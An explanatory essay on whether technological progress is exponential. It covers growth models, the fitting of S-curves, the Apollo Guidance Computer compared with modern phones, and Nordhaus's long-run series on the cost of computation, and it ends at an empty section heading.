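# Whether technological progress is exponential: computing since the Moon landing, cumulative advances and predictions of sudden change

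## What "exponential" means and what the argument claims

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every period, so the quantity always takes the same time to double, as savings do at a fixed rate of compound interest. A popular argument about technology relies heavily on the word. Its proponents start from the observation that computers have become millions of times better since the Moon landing of 1969. They add that each technology helps people build the next, and conclude that a sudden transformation must follow, meaning a change in the economy or in artificial intelligence that is much faster than the trend before it and is over within a few years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this conclusion famous in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and it is still current. Fortune (2026) reported in July that remarks by two AI leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had brought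 fresh attention to the term "singularity".

People often use "exponential" to mean only "very fast", and some disputes arise from this loose usage. Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes one between Kurzweil and Ilkka Tuomi, a critic who had denied that computing trends were exponential. Kurzweil replied by comparing a computer at MIT in 1967, which ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars, with a later one that ran a billion per second and cost him $2,000. He wrote that if Tuomi was right, these machines never existed. Tuomi, however, was using the word strictly and had not denied that computers had improved. Two machines can't establish that a trend is exponential in the strict sense, because they give only the average rate of improvement between two dates and don't show how the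 rate varied in between.

### Five shapes of growth

Let *y* be the quantity and *t* the time. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period (y = a + bt). Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period (y = a·e^(gt), where e is about 2.718 and g is the growth rate). In super-exponential growth, the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth (y = C/(T − t)) is a super-exponential type in which y reaches infinity at the finite date T. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near a ceiling L. Its most common formula is the logistic, y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the inflection point, when the curve is at half its ceiling and stops speeding up.

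The examples below all start at 1.

| Shape | Formula | t=0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Super-exponential | 2^(t²/6) | 1 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 2.83 | 6.35 | 18.0 | 64 | 287 |
| Hyperbolic | 7/(7 − t) | 1 | 1.17 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 3.50 | 7 | infinite |
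| S-curve | 20/(1 + 19·2^(−t)) | 1 | 1.90 | 3.48 | 5.93 | 9.14 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 17.4 |

The hyperbolic row doesn't catch up with the linear row until t = 6, and one period later it has no finite value.

Dividing each value by the one before it shows which kind of growth a series follows. According to MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?*, a constant factor means exponential growth, a rising factor means faster growth, and a falling factor means slower growth. In its example, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, the steps get bigger but the factors fall from 4 to 2.25, 1.78, 1.56 and 1.44, so growth that speeds up in absolute terms may still be slower than exponential. The growth factor for the capacity of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, also fell. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, capacity quadrupled every three years for two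 decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

A single equation covers most of these cases: dy/dt = a·y^(1+k). Here dy/dt is the speed of growth, and k measures how strongly that speed depends on the current size of y. If k is 0, growth is exponential. If k is negative, growth is slower than exponential, and at k = −1 it is linear. If k is above 0, even slightly, y reaches infinity at a finite date.

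In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the year 0 to 1958. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the best value of k was about 1. With k = 1 the solution is the hyperbolic formula C/(T − t), and each doubling takes half the time remaining before T. Von Foerster's T was 13 November 2026, so his formula had population doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

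The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, but the fit was serious. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) cites a historian who finds the formula's population totals fairly accurate until about 1993. But the growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). A trend in growth can therefore break 25 years before the totals visibly leave the curve, which is a good reason to check growth rates as well as totals.

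### Doubling time and logarithmic rates

The doubling time of an exponential follows from its formula. Call it D. After D has passed, the quantity is twice what it was:

a·e^(g(t+D)) = 2·a·e^(gt)

Dividing both sides by a·e^(gt) leaves e^(gD) = 2, and so

D = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

The starting level and the date have both dropped out, which is why the doubling time is the same everywhere on the curve.

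The g in this formula is a logarithmic rate, which differs from the ordinary percentage rate r. If a quantity grows by r in a year, then g = ln(1 + r).

| Ordinary growth per year | Logarithmic rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0198 | 35 years |
| 10% | 0.0953 | 7.3 years |
| 41.4% | 0.347 | 2 years |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year |
| 900% | 2.303 | 0.30 years |

The difference hardly matters at 2%, but at 100%, putting g = 1 into the formula gives a doubling time of about eight months for something that doubles once a year. The gap is larger still for one trend in AI. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures software tasks by how long they take a human professional, and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length doubles every 196.5 days. That is a logarithmic rate of 1.29 a year and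 an ordinary rate of 263% a year, so "129%" and "263%" can both describe the same trend.

Economists and forecasters use logarithmic rates despite this inconvenience because the rates can be added. A rise of 100% followed by a fall of 50% returns a quantity to its starting value, which is not obvious from the percentages. The logarithmic changes are +0.693 and −0.693, which sum to zero.

### Logarithmic scales and the missing "knee"

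Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives ln y = ln a + gt, a straight line with slope g. Charts of technological progress therefore usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 equally spaced. On such a chart, exponential growth is a straight line, super-exponential growth curves upwards, and an S-curve flattens out.

This holds only if the horizontal axis shows ordinary time. Roodman makes hyperbolic growth appear as a straight line by spacing the dates according to the logarithm of the years left before a chosen end date. A reader who looks only at the vertical axis could mistake that line for exponential growth.

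On an ordinary chart, an exponential seems to lie flat for a long time and then shoot up, and Kurzweil called the place where it turns the "knee". In *Singularity is near*, amitp (2005) objected that exponential curves have no knee because they have no scale of their own. Since a·e^(g(t+s)) = e^(gs) × a·e^(gt), moving along the curve by any time s has the same effect as multiplying the whole curve by a constant, so every stretch is a scaled copy of any other of the same length. The bend always appears about 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge of the chart, where the line passes a tenth of the chart's height. On a plot of 2^t from t = 0 to 10, the curve seems to take off at about t = 6.7. If the plot runs to t = 20, the take-off moves to about 16.7, and the curve's height at t = 10 is indistinguishable from zero.

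The writer Kevin Kelly concluded in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an observer at any date in an exponential process would see the take-off happening around that date. Altman concedes this in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded the mathematics of the "knee" but kept his conclusion. He pointed out that only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000 in three yearly doublings. Ten years later, three yearly doublings took it from 10 million to 80 million, and the world changed. This is a fair point and the best version of the "knee", but the threshold it describes depended on what people could do with a network of that size, which can't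 be worked out from a growth rate. Anyone who expects a similar threshold in computing or AI has to study what the machines can do at each level.

### Why early S-curves pass for exponentials

Nothing physical grows without limit, so an exponential trend must eventually slow. Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that this refutes Kurzweil, because there are no exponentials, only S-curves. It is hard to know where on the S-curve a technology is.

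The logistic curve follows the equation y′ = k(1 − y/L)y. While y is small compared with the ceiling L, the bracket is nearly 1, so the equation is approximately y′ = ky, which describes a pure exponential. When the logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the curve's current value.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential too high by |
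|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 13% | 15% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

Modis regards an exponential and an S-curve as impossible to confuse once the gap between them reaches 15%. A technology that improved a million-fold in all, which is about 20 doublings, would reach 5% of its ceiling only after more than 15 of them. Until then, an exponential would fit to within about 5%, which is less than the error in most historical price data. In actual data on cumulative US oil production, Modis finds that an exponential fits the years from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve, and that the two diverge only after that.

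Even a careful fit to the early data usually can't find the ceiling, according to Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. Early data carry plenty of information about the growth rate k but almost none about the ceiling L, because the braking term has little effect at first. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even endless measurements without error could not distinguish between curves with different ceilings.

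Noise in the data biases fitted S-curves toward levelling off too early and too low. The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that they flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and Sandberg and colleagues find that forecasters typically place the turning point close to the present. One of their examples is a July 2020 paper that predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

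The same thing has happened with METR's task lengths. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its inflection level, so this fit left room for only one more doubling after that date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reproduce METR's chart up to May 2026, and it still rises exponentially. At the long-run pace, task lengths double about 1.7 times in the eleven months after the inflection point. Ge and colleagues did not offer their curve as a forecast, and they said that the data alone could not rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. The newer models rule out the low ceiling in that fit, but the data still allow an exponential or an S-curve with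 a higher ceiling.

### What the numbers in computing measure

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a computer's version of a decimal number, and adding or multiplying two of them counts as one operation. A machine that performs a trillion operations each second runs at 10¹² FLOP/s. The speeds of two machines are comparable only if both work with the same number of digits, since less precise arithmetic runs faster. A maker's peak figure is usually higher than the speed a real program reaches.

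Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar buys. It rises when machines get faster or cheaper, and the logarithmic rates of the two changes add. If speed grows at 0.30 a year while the price falls at 0.10, price-performance grows at 0.40. Muehlhauser and Rieber think it is a reasonable measure to track, because most buyers care about how much computing they get for their money and care little about how the processor does it.

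Comparisons over long periods also need to adjust for inflation. Suppose a computer of a given speed costs $1,000 in two different years, and prices in general double in between. Its price-performance is unchanged in ordinary dollars but has doubled in constant dollars, because $1,000 buys half as much of everything else in the later year. Adjusting for inflation therefore makes progress in computing look faster. The correction is small over three years, but at 3% annual inflation it reaches a factor of 4.4 over fifty years.

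### The argument as three claims

With these terms the argument comes apart into claims that need different evidence:

1. Computing has improved exponentially.
2. It did so because advances build on one another.
3. A sudden transformation will therefore follow.

The claim that computing has improved exponentially is historical. The evidence supports it if many measurements of one quantity, in constant dollars, lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with about the same doubling time in each decade. Lengthening doubling times count against it, as do results that depend on the choice of measure. For example, processor clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially. The claim is therefore true or false only once "computing" is defined as something specific.

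Even a perfect exponential would not prove that progress came from advances building on one another, because a research budget that grows every year could produce the same curve. Progress per unit of effort is better evidence. If existing knowledge makes new knowledge sufficiently easier to produce, a constant number of researchers could sustain a constant percentage rate of improvement. If sustaining that rate takes more researchers each decade, this effect is weaker than the argument needs. Roodman notes that keeping up with Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, is getting more expensive.

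The prediction of a sudden transformation does not follow from the other two claims, even if both are true, because such a transformation would be a break from growth at a constant percentage. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. The prediction needs a further premise, which could be either a threshold of the kind Kurzweil saw in the Internet or feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described such a feedback loop, in which people build computers more intelligent than themselves and those computers design better ones still.

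For the economic version of the prediction, Davidson counts growth as "explosive" when gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, rises by more than 30% a year, doubling in 2.6 years or less. The last doubling that Roodman records took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. It would be evidence for the prediction if doubling times shrank from 19 years towards 2.6, or if AI systems were shown to speed up their own improvement by more at each step. It would be evidence against the prediction if computing improved a thousand-fold over several decades while output kept growing at the same rate.

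## The Apollo Guidance Computer and the modern phone

The best-known evidence that computers have become millions of times better is a comparison between a modern phone and the Apollo Guidance Computer, which helped steer Apollo 11 to the Moon in July 1969. The phone is better by any measure, but the factor ranges from about 2,400 to 300 million, depending on what one compares.

### The machine and its cost

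MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory began designing the computer in August 1961, and Raytheon built about 75 between 1963 and 1969, according to *Introduction to the Apollo Guidance Computer*. Eldon Hall led the hardware design. The specifications below are for Block II, the version that flew on every crewed mission. They come from Hall (1972), except the number of chips, which comes from Hall (1966), *Case History of the Apollo Guidance Computer*.

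| Property | Block II computer |
|---|---|
| Erasable memory | 2,048 words (15 bits each, plus a check bit) |
| Fixed memory | 36,864 words |
| Time for one addition | 23.4 microseconds |
| Time for one multiplication | 46.8 microseconds |
| Logic gates | 5,600, in 2,800 chips |
| Volume | 0.97 cubic feet (27 litres) |
| Weight | 70 pounds (32 kg) |
| Power | 55 watts |

Erasable memory corresponds to a phone's working memory, or RAM. Fixed memory held the programs. The factory encoded them in the pattern of wires it wove through magnetic cores, so nobody could alter a program after manufacture. The weaving took two months, according to *When 100 Flops/Watt Was a Giant Leap* (Miller, 2019).

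NASA bought the computers under contract and they never had a market price, but two figures set a lower and upper limit on their cost. The 2,800 chips in each computer came to $70,000, at about $25 a chip. Miller puts the whole guidance and navigation system at $600 million in 1965 dollars, or $8 million for each of the 75 computers. That sum also covered other parts, such as optics and motion sensors, so each computer cost somewhere between the two figures.

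### Chip prices and the 60% claim

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. Chips were barely on the market when MIT chose them for the Apollo computer in 1962. In *The Apollo Guidance Computer*, Hall recalls paying $1,000 each for chips to evaluate and about $25 each by 1964–65, apparently a 40-fold fall in about five years.

Much of this fall came from a change of product. Texas Instruments made the $1,000 chips by hand, joining the components with gold wires. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) explains that there were only 64 of them and that the Navy paid because Hall wanted them for the Polaris missile. Hall's *Integrated Circuits in the Apollo Guidance Computer* reports that MIT ordered them in 1959 and received them in late 1962. By then a rival, Fairchild Semiconductor, could print the connections directly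 onto the silicon. In early 1962 it delivered 100 chips at $43.50 each within days.

The later prices allow a fairer comparison. Each chip in Block I, the earlier version of the computer, held one logic gate, a circuit that combines a few on/off signals into one, and Laws gives an average price of $20–30 per chip. The Block II chip cost about the same but held two gates, so a gate cost about $12.50. If the first Fairchild chips also held one gate each, the price per gate still fell fast, about 3.5-fold in three years, halving about every 1.7 years.

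Apollo also paid far more than ordinary customers. In November 1965 a commercial Fairchild chip with two slightly simpler gates cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). The extra money largely paid for reliability. MIT would reject a batch of 5,000 chips if more than one failed from corrosion, and only about 10% of the chips on a wafer were good enough for aerospace use, according to Andrew Butrica's chapter in Dick's *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight* (2015).

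Many accounts credit Apollo with creating the chip industry, often citing the share of chips it used. Laws writes that the project consumed 60% of US chip production in 1963. NASA makes the stronger claim that MIT had consumed 60% of the world's available chips by that year. Neither gives a source for the 60% figure.

Sales figures contradict the claim that Apollo bought 60% of US chips in 1963. US manufacturers shipped $16 million worth of chips that year, according to History of Computer Communications, so a 60% share would have been $9.6 million. The nearly 200,000 chips for Block I cost $4–6 million. Even if MIT and Raytheon had bought all of them in 1963, Apollo's share would have been 25–38%, and they probably bought many of them later. Hall's 1966 report lists the test history of 17 computers, only two of which had begun testing by the end of 1963.

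Butrica's figures imply an even lower share. He reports shipments of 4.5 million chips in 1963, which would make the entire Block I order about 4% of the total. He also cites an estimate that the Defense Department bought 94% of all chips that year, leaving 6% for everyone else, unless the estimate counts NASA's purchases as military. The 4.5 million is hard to reconcile with sales of $16 million, because the average price would then be below $4, and bulk buyers had paid $50 per chip the year before. The count may include simpler kinds of circuit. The 60% figure might be true of a few months, or of one supplier's output, but it can't be right for US production in 1963.

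Apollo was the largest single user of chips until 1965, when the Minuteman II missile overtook it, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Its orders also put pressure on manufacturing. In 1963, when Fairchild was struggling to meet demand, a technician named Ed Porter suggested growing an extra layer of silicon on the wafer, a method that transistor makers had recently developed. Laws reports that this raised the yield of working chips more than 25-fold.

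### How much better is a phone?

For the fiftieth anniversary of the landing, The Conversation compared the Apollo computer with the latest phones. The Apollo computer had 2,048 words of 16 bits, or 32,768 bits, of working memory. A phone with 4 GB has 34,359,738,368 bits, which is 1,048,576 (2²⁰) times as many. Working memory therefore doubled 20 times in 50 years, or once every 2.5 years on average.

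The speed comparison is less sound. The Conversation compares the Apollo computer's 0.043 MHz with an iPhone's 2,490 MHz and concludes that the phone has "over 100,000 times the processing power", but the ratio of those speeds is about 58,000.

The units are also a problem. The Apollo computer took 23.4 microseconds to do an addition, so it could do about 42,700 per second, or 0.043 million. The "0.043 MHz" is therefore almost certainly a rate of additions, whereas the phone's 2,490 MHz is a clock rate, the number of basic steps its processor takes per second. The Apollo computer's clock ran at 1.024 MHz, according to Miller, so the ratio of clock rates is only about 2,400.

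But clock rates understate the improvement because a modern processor does more in each step. If one core of the phone's processor completes four additions per step, it does about 10 billion per second, or 233,000 times as many as the Apollo computer. "Over 100,000 times" may therefore be more accurate than the 58,000 times that the source's own figures imply.

Comparisons in FLOP/s can make a phone 100 million to 300 million times faster than the Apollo computer. Miller credits the Apollo computer with about 259 FLOP/s per watt, or roughly 14,000 FLOP/s at 55 watts. This matches one operation every 70.2 microseconds, Miller's time for a multiplication. FLOP/s is a loose term here, because the machine had no floating-point arithmetic and its programmers had to keep track of the decimal point themselves. A phone would need 1.4 to 4.3 trillion FLOP/s to reach those ratios. Only a recent phone's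 graphics processor could come near that, by working on many numbers at once.

The table turns each ratio into an average doubling time. The last row runs to 2026 and the others to 2019.

| Measure | Phone ÷ Apollo computer | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 2,400 | 11.2 | 4.4 years |
| Phone's clock rate ÷ Apollo's additions per second | 58,000 | 15.8 | 3.2 years |
| Additions per second (one core, four per step) | 233,000 | 17.8 | 2.8 years |
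| Working memory | 1.05 million | 20 | 2.5 years |
| Permanent storage (512 GB phone) | 7.5 million | 22.8 | 2.2 years |
| FLOP/s | 100–300 million | 26.6–28.2 | 2.0–2.1 years |

"Millions of times better" is therefore right for memory and storage, too high for clock rate and too low for peak arithmetic. Seemingly small differences in doubling time lead to very different forecasts. Over the next ten years, a doubling time of 4.4 years gives a fivefold improvement, while one of 2 years gives a 32-fold improvement.

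### What two endpoints hide

Comparing the phone with the Apollo computer, like comparing Kurzweil's two machines, gives only an average rate of growth, however good the measure. Three imaginary histories show how much the growth could have varied along the way. In each, working memory grows by the same factor of 1,048,576 between 1969 and 2019.

| History | Growth by 1994 | Growth by 2019 | Further growth by 2044 at the latest pace |
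|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years throughout | 1,024-fold | 1,048,576-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Every 1.7 years, then every 5 years from 1994 | 32,768-fold | 1,048,576-fold | 32-fold |
| Every 5 years, then every 1.7 years from 1994 | 32-fold | 1,048,576-fold | 32,768-fold |

Only the first history is exponential throughout. Someone who knew only the Apollo computer and the 2019 phone couldn't tell which of the three histories had happened, yet extending them to 2044 gives results that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

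Newer phones show that a 50-year average can hide a recent change of pace almost completely. According to BGR's *Is An iPhone Actually More Powerful Than NASA's Apollo 11 Computers?*, the iPhone 17 Pro of 2025 has 12 GB of working memory, about 2.9 million times as much as the Apollo computer. Measured from 1969, the average doubling time rose only from 2.5 years to 2.6. But memory grew from 4 GB to 12 GB in the last six years of that period, which means it doubled only every 3.8 years. This doesn't prove that memory technology slowed down, because phone makers fit as much memory as they think their customers need.

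The starting date is also debatable. MIT released the Block II design for production in July 1965, so the design was four years old when the computer landed on the Moon. Counting from 1965 instead of 1969 lengthens the doubling time for memory from 2.5 years to 2.7.

### A spacecraft computer as a baseline

The Apollo computer was not typical of 1969 either. During the Apollo 11 landing it signalled several alarms because a radar in the wrong mode was wasting its processing time. The trade magazine Datamation then criticised it as too slow. Hall accepted that several minicomputers were by then at least ten times faster, but added that none could match its small size and low power consumption. If the comparison started from a machine ten times faster, the ratio would fall from 58,000 to 5,800 and the doubling time would rise from 3.2 years to 4.

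The choice of the later machine matters just as much. The Conversation also compared the Apollo computer with the TI-84, a school calculator released in 2004 that had 32 times as much working memory. That is five doublings in 35 years, or one every seven years. But a calculator is a poor measure of computing in 2004, because its makers wanted it to be cheap and simple. The Apollo computer's designers had unusual priorities too, and gave up speed to save weight and power.

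Price is a bigger difficulty, because the Apollo computer's cost lies somewhere between roughly $580,000 and $67 million in 2019 dollars. Compared with a $1,000 phone with 4 GB, memory per dollar doubled every 1.7 years using the lower figure and every 1.4 years using the higher one. Both rates exaggerate progress in ordinary computing, because NASA was also paying for a machine that could survive a trip to the Moon.

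The onboard computer did only part of the computing behind the landing. IBM mainframes in Houston did the primary navigation, according to All About Circuits' *One Giant Leap for Engineering Kind*. In 1964 NASA's installation there weighed 8 tons, drew 125 kilowatts and delivered about 1 FLOP/s per watt, according to Miller. That is about 125,000 FLOP/s, nine times the Apollo computer's speed, although the Apollo computer did about 259 times as much per watt. By 1969 Houston had moved to IBM's newer System/360 mainframes, which were presumably faster. MIT used two System/360 mainframes to simulate flights, and a full flight program needed 1,000 to 1,200 test runs.

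A phone with 1.4 to 4.3 trillion FLOP/s would be 11 to 34 million times faster than the 1964 System/360 installation. This implies that speed doubled about every 2.5 years from 1964 to 2026, compared with about every 2 years when the Apollo computer is the baseline. The System/360 is a better baseline for measuring price-performance because IBM sold and leased it to ordinary businesses at published prices.

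## The cost of a computation, 1850 to 2022

The System/360 is one of 253 devices in the longest record of the cost of computing, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus published in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). The record runs from clerks working by hand to the personal computers of 2006. It includes many machines from the decades after the Second World War, so it can show whether the pace of improvement was steady, unlike a comparison of only two machines, such as the Apollo computer and a phone.

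### How Nordhaus built the series

Nordhaus measures computing speed relative to a person calculating by hand. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two such numbers in 80 seconds scores 1. The VAX-11/780, a minicomputer that later became a standard reference for comparing computer speeds, scores about 150 million.

No single test suits both a clerk and a personal computer, so Nordhaus linked several. For devices up to about 1944, he used the time they took to add. If a machine couldn't multiply, he assumed its operator multiplied by adding repeatedly. For early electronic computers, he used a formula that combined calculating speed with memory and word length, the number of digits a machine handles at once. For recent computers, he used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programs that testers run on each machine. The main one came from SPEC, an industry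 consortium, and its 2000 edition included compiling software, playing chess and recognising faces.

Errors can build up along such a chain, and Nordhaus checked for this. A colleague had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds, and a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds. Nordhaus put the results into a formula devised by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

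The numerator represents the information handled in each operation, and the denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. By this formula the Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person, while the chained index gave 410 billion. The 15% difference is small relative to a factor of that size, although the check covered only arithmetic.

Nordhaus converted speed into cost by first working out what it costs to own a machine for each hour of use. He assumed 10% a year for interest, 10% a year for loss of value and 2,000 hours of use a year, so a $1,000 computer costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour. He then added operating costs, divided by the machine's speed and removed inflation. The percentages are crude, but they are the same for every machine, so changing them would raise or lower all the capital costs together and hardly affect how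 fast they fell.

### The break around 1944

From 1850 to 2006 the cost of a computation fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion. It halved about 43 times in those 156 years, or once every 3.7 years on average, but this average doesn't fit the period before the Second World War or the period after it.

Computing made little progress before the Second World War. Nordhaus's median cost for a million units of computing power, in 2006 dollars, fell only fivefold, from $458 for hand calculation to $92 for the machines of 1900–39. In 1909 the Burroughs company advertised that a clerk with its adding machine could do nine minutes' work in a minute and a half. Even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in a contest in Tokyo, adding columns of 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, compared with the operator's 120.

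The early data are poor. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but trusted the figures for only 12, and estimates of an early machine's performance could differ by a factor of three. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long-run series and finds pre-war growth "ambiguous and small". In one series, computing per dollar rose tenfold in about 20 years, doubling about every six years. In Nordhaus's regression, cost fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, a rate statistically indistinguishable from no change.

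From 1945 to 1955 costs halved about every 18 months, as engineers replaced mechanical calculators with electronic machines that could store their own programs. The contrast with the earlier period is far too large for bad data to explain. A statistical test for a change of trend puts the most likely year at 1944, though it can't rule out the years on either side. A single exponential therefore can't describe the whole record from 1850.

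### The pace in each decade

Nordhaus checked whether the trend was steady after the break by fitting a line to the logarithm of cost and letting its slope change every ten years. The table shows his slopes converted to halving times.

| Period | Logarithmic rate of fall per year | Halving time | Total fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 0.451 | 1.5 years | 91-fold |
| 1955–65 | 0.425 | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
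| 1965–75 | 0.363 | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975–85 | 0.216 | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985–95 | 0.743 | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 1.1 years | 800-fold |

Progress in computing seems to have slowed for forty years and then more than tripled in pace. The evidence for the gradual slowing is weak, because none of the changes of slope in 1955, 1965 and 1975 is clearly significant, but the acceleration in 1985 is highly significant. Nordhaus could not explain why progress had slowed before 1985.

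AI Impacts reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found much the same pattern in 2008, with slow growth in the 1970s and 1980s and faster growth afterwards. Their result is weaker confirmation than an independent study would be, because they took their data from a list of computers compiled by John McCallum, which Nordhaus's 2007 series also draws on.

### From 1969 to 2006

The improvement since the year of the Moon landing follows from the sum of the yearly rates:

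(6 × 0.363) + (10 × 0.216) + (10 × 0.743) + (11 × 0.608) ≈ 18.5

Raising e to that power gives about 100 million, so a dollar bought roughly 100 million times as much computation in 2006 as in 1969. The cost of computation halved every 1.4 years on average.

Nordhaus's median costs provide a check on this. The median fell 250-million-fold, from $0.0338 in the 1960s to $0.000000000137 in 2000–06. The annual rates he derives from these medians imply that the typical machines in the two groups were about 40 years apart. Scaled down to 37 years, the fall is about 50-million-fold. He also fitted a straight line to the years 1969–2005, and its slope implies a 140-million-fold fall over 37 years. These two 37-year results and the earlier one differ by at most a factor of three, which is less than two doublings out of about 27.

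The table of medians appears to contain a misprint. It gives the cost in the 1950s as 7.64E+01, or $76.40, three times the figure for the 1940s, although computers had become 70 times faster. Nordhaus's growth rates for the same decades fit only a cost of 7.64E–01, or 76 cents, so the exponent has probably lost its minus sign. The error doesn't affect the calculation from 1969.

"Millions of times better since the Moon landing" is therefore an understatement for computation per dollar. But the improvement was very uneven. The cost of a computation fell 77-fold from 1969 to 1985, then 1.3 million-fold from 1985 to 2006.

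### Processors after 2000

Nordhaus updated his series in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) and found that the cost of a computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012. He added that chips might have been improving more slowly over the previous decade. Such a slowdown would barely change an average taken over 72 years.

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), the Cambridge economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton looked at the later years separately. They matched SPEC scores with the prices of several hundred processors and kept Nordhaus's assumptions about interest, depreciation and hours of use. Their four benchmarks test whole-number and floating-point arithmetic, each in a "speed" version, which times a single task, and a "rate" version, which measures how much work a machine completes when it runs many copies of a task at once.

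The rates are base-10 logarithms, so reading them as ordinary percentages badly underestimates progress. Average processor cost fell by 0.195 a year in 2000–05. A halving is log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, so the cost halved every 0.301/0.195 = 1.5 years. Reading 0.195 as a natural logarithm would give a halving time of 3.6 years.

| Measure | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, many tasks | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
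| Whole numbers, one task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Floating point, many tasks | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Floating point, one task | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | cost rose |
| Average of the four rates | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |
| Graphics chips | no data | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.7 years |

On all four benchmarks, costs fell more slowly in each period than in the one before, although the changes for whole-number speed are not statistically significant. The two many-task benchmarks also give halving times for 2000–05 close to Nordhaus's 1.1 years for 1995–2006. The slowdown is therefore unlikely to be just an effect of switching from his data to the benchmark data. It occurred partly because clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s.

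The 21-year figure is much less certain. It is an average of four benchmarks, and computing got cheaper on three of them but more expensive on the fourth. Without the fourth, the average halving time for 2015–22 is 7.7 years. The single-task benchmarks also understate what a modern processor can do, because a buyer pays for many cores, or separate processing units, and a program that does one thing at a time may use only one.

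The choice of periods matters too. Coyle and Hampton repeated the analysis with breaks in 2006, 2013 and 2017 instead of 2005 and 2015. With these breaks, average cost was flat or rose slightly from 2013 to 2017, then halved every 4.7 years. This looks more like a pause followed by a slower decline in cost than like seven years of near-stagnation.

It isn't clear when the slowdown began. The working paper dates it to the mid-2010s, "but not earlier", while the abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), gives 2010. The average processor figures put the start even earlier, because the halving time more than doubled after 2005.

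Two other sources support a slowdown before 2015. Using data from about 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts estimates that the cheapest hardware was on course to fall tenfold in price every 10 to 16 years, or by half every three to five years. In *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, Adams and Sawyer (2024) report how Intel processors priced between $200 and $299 scored on PassMark, another benchmark. The average score rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, doubling only about every 6.4 years. Adjusting for inflation would shorten that doubling time a little.

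### Graphics chips

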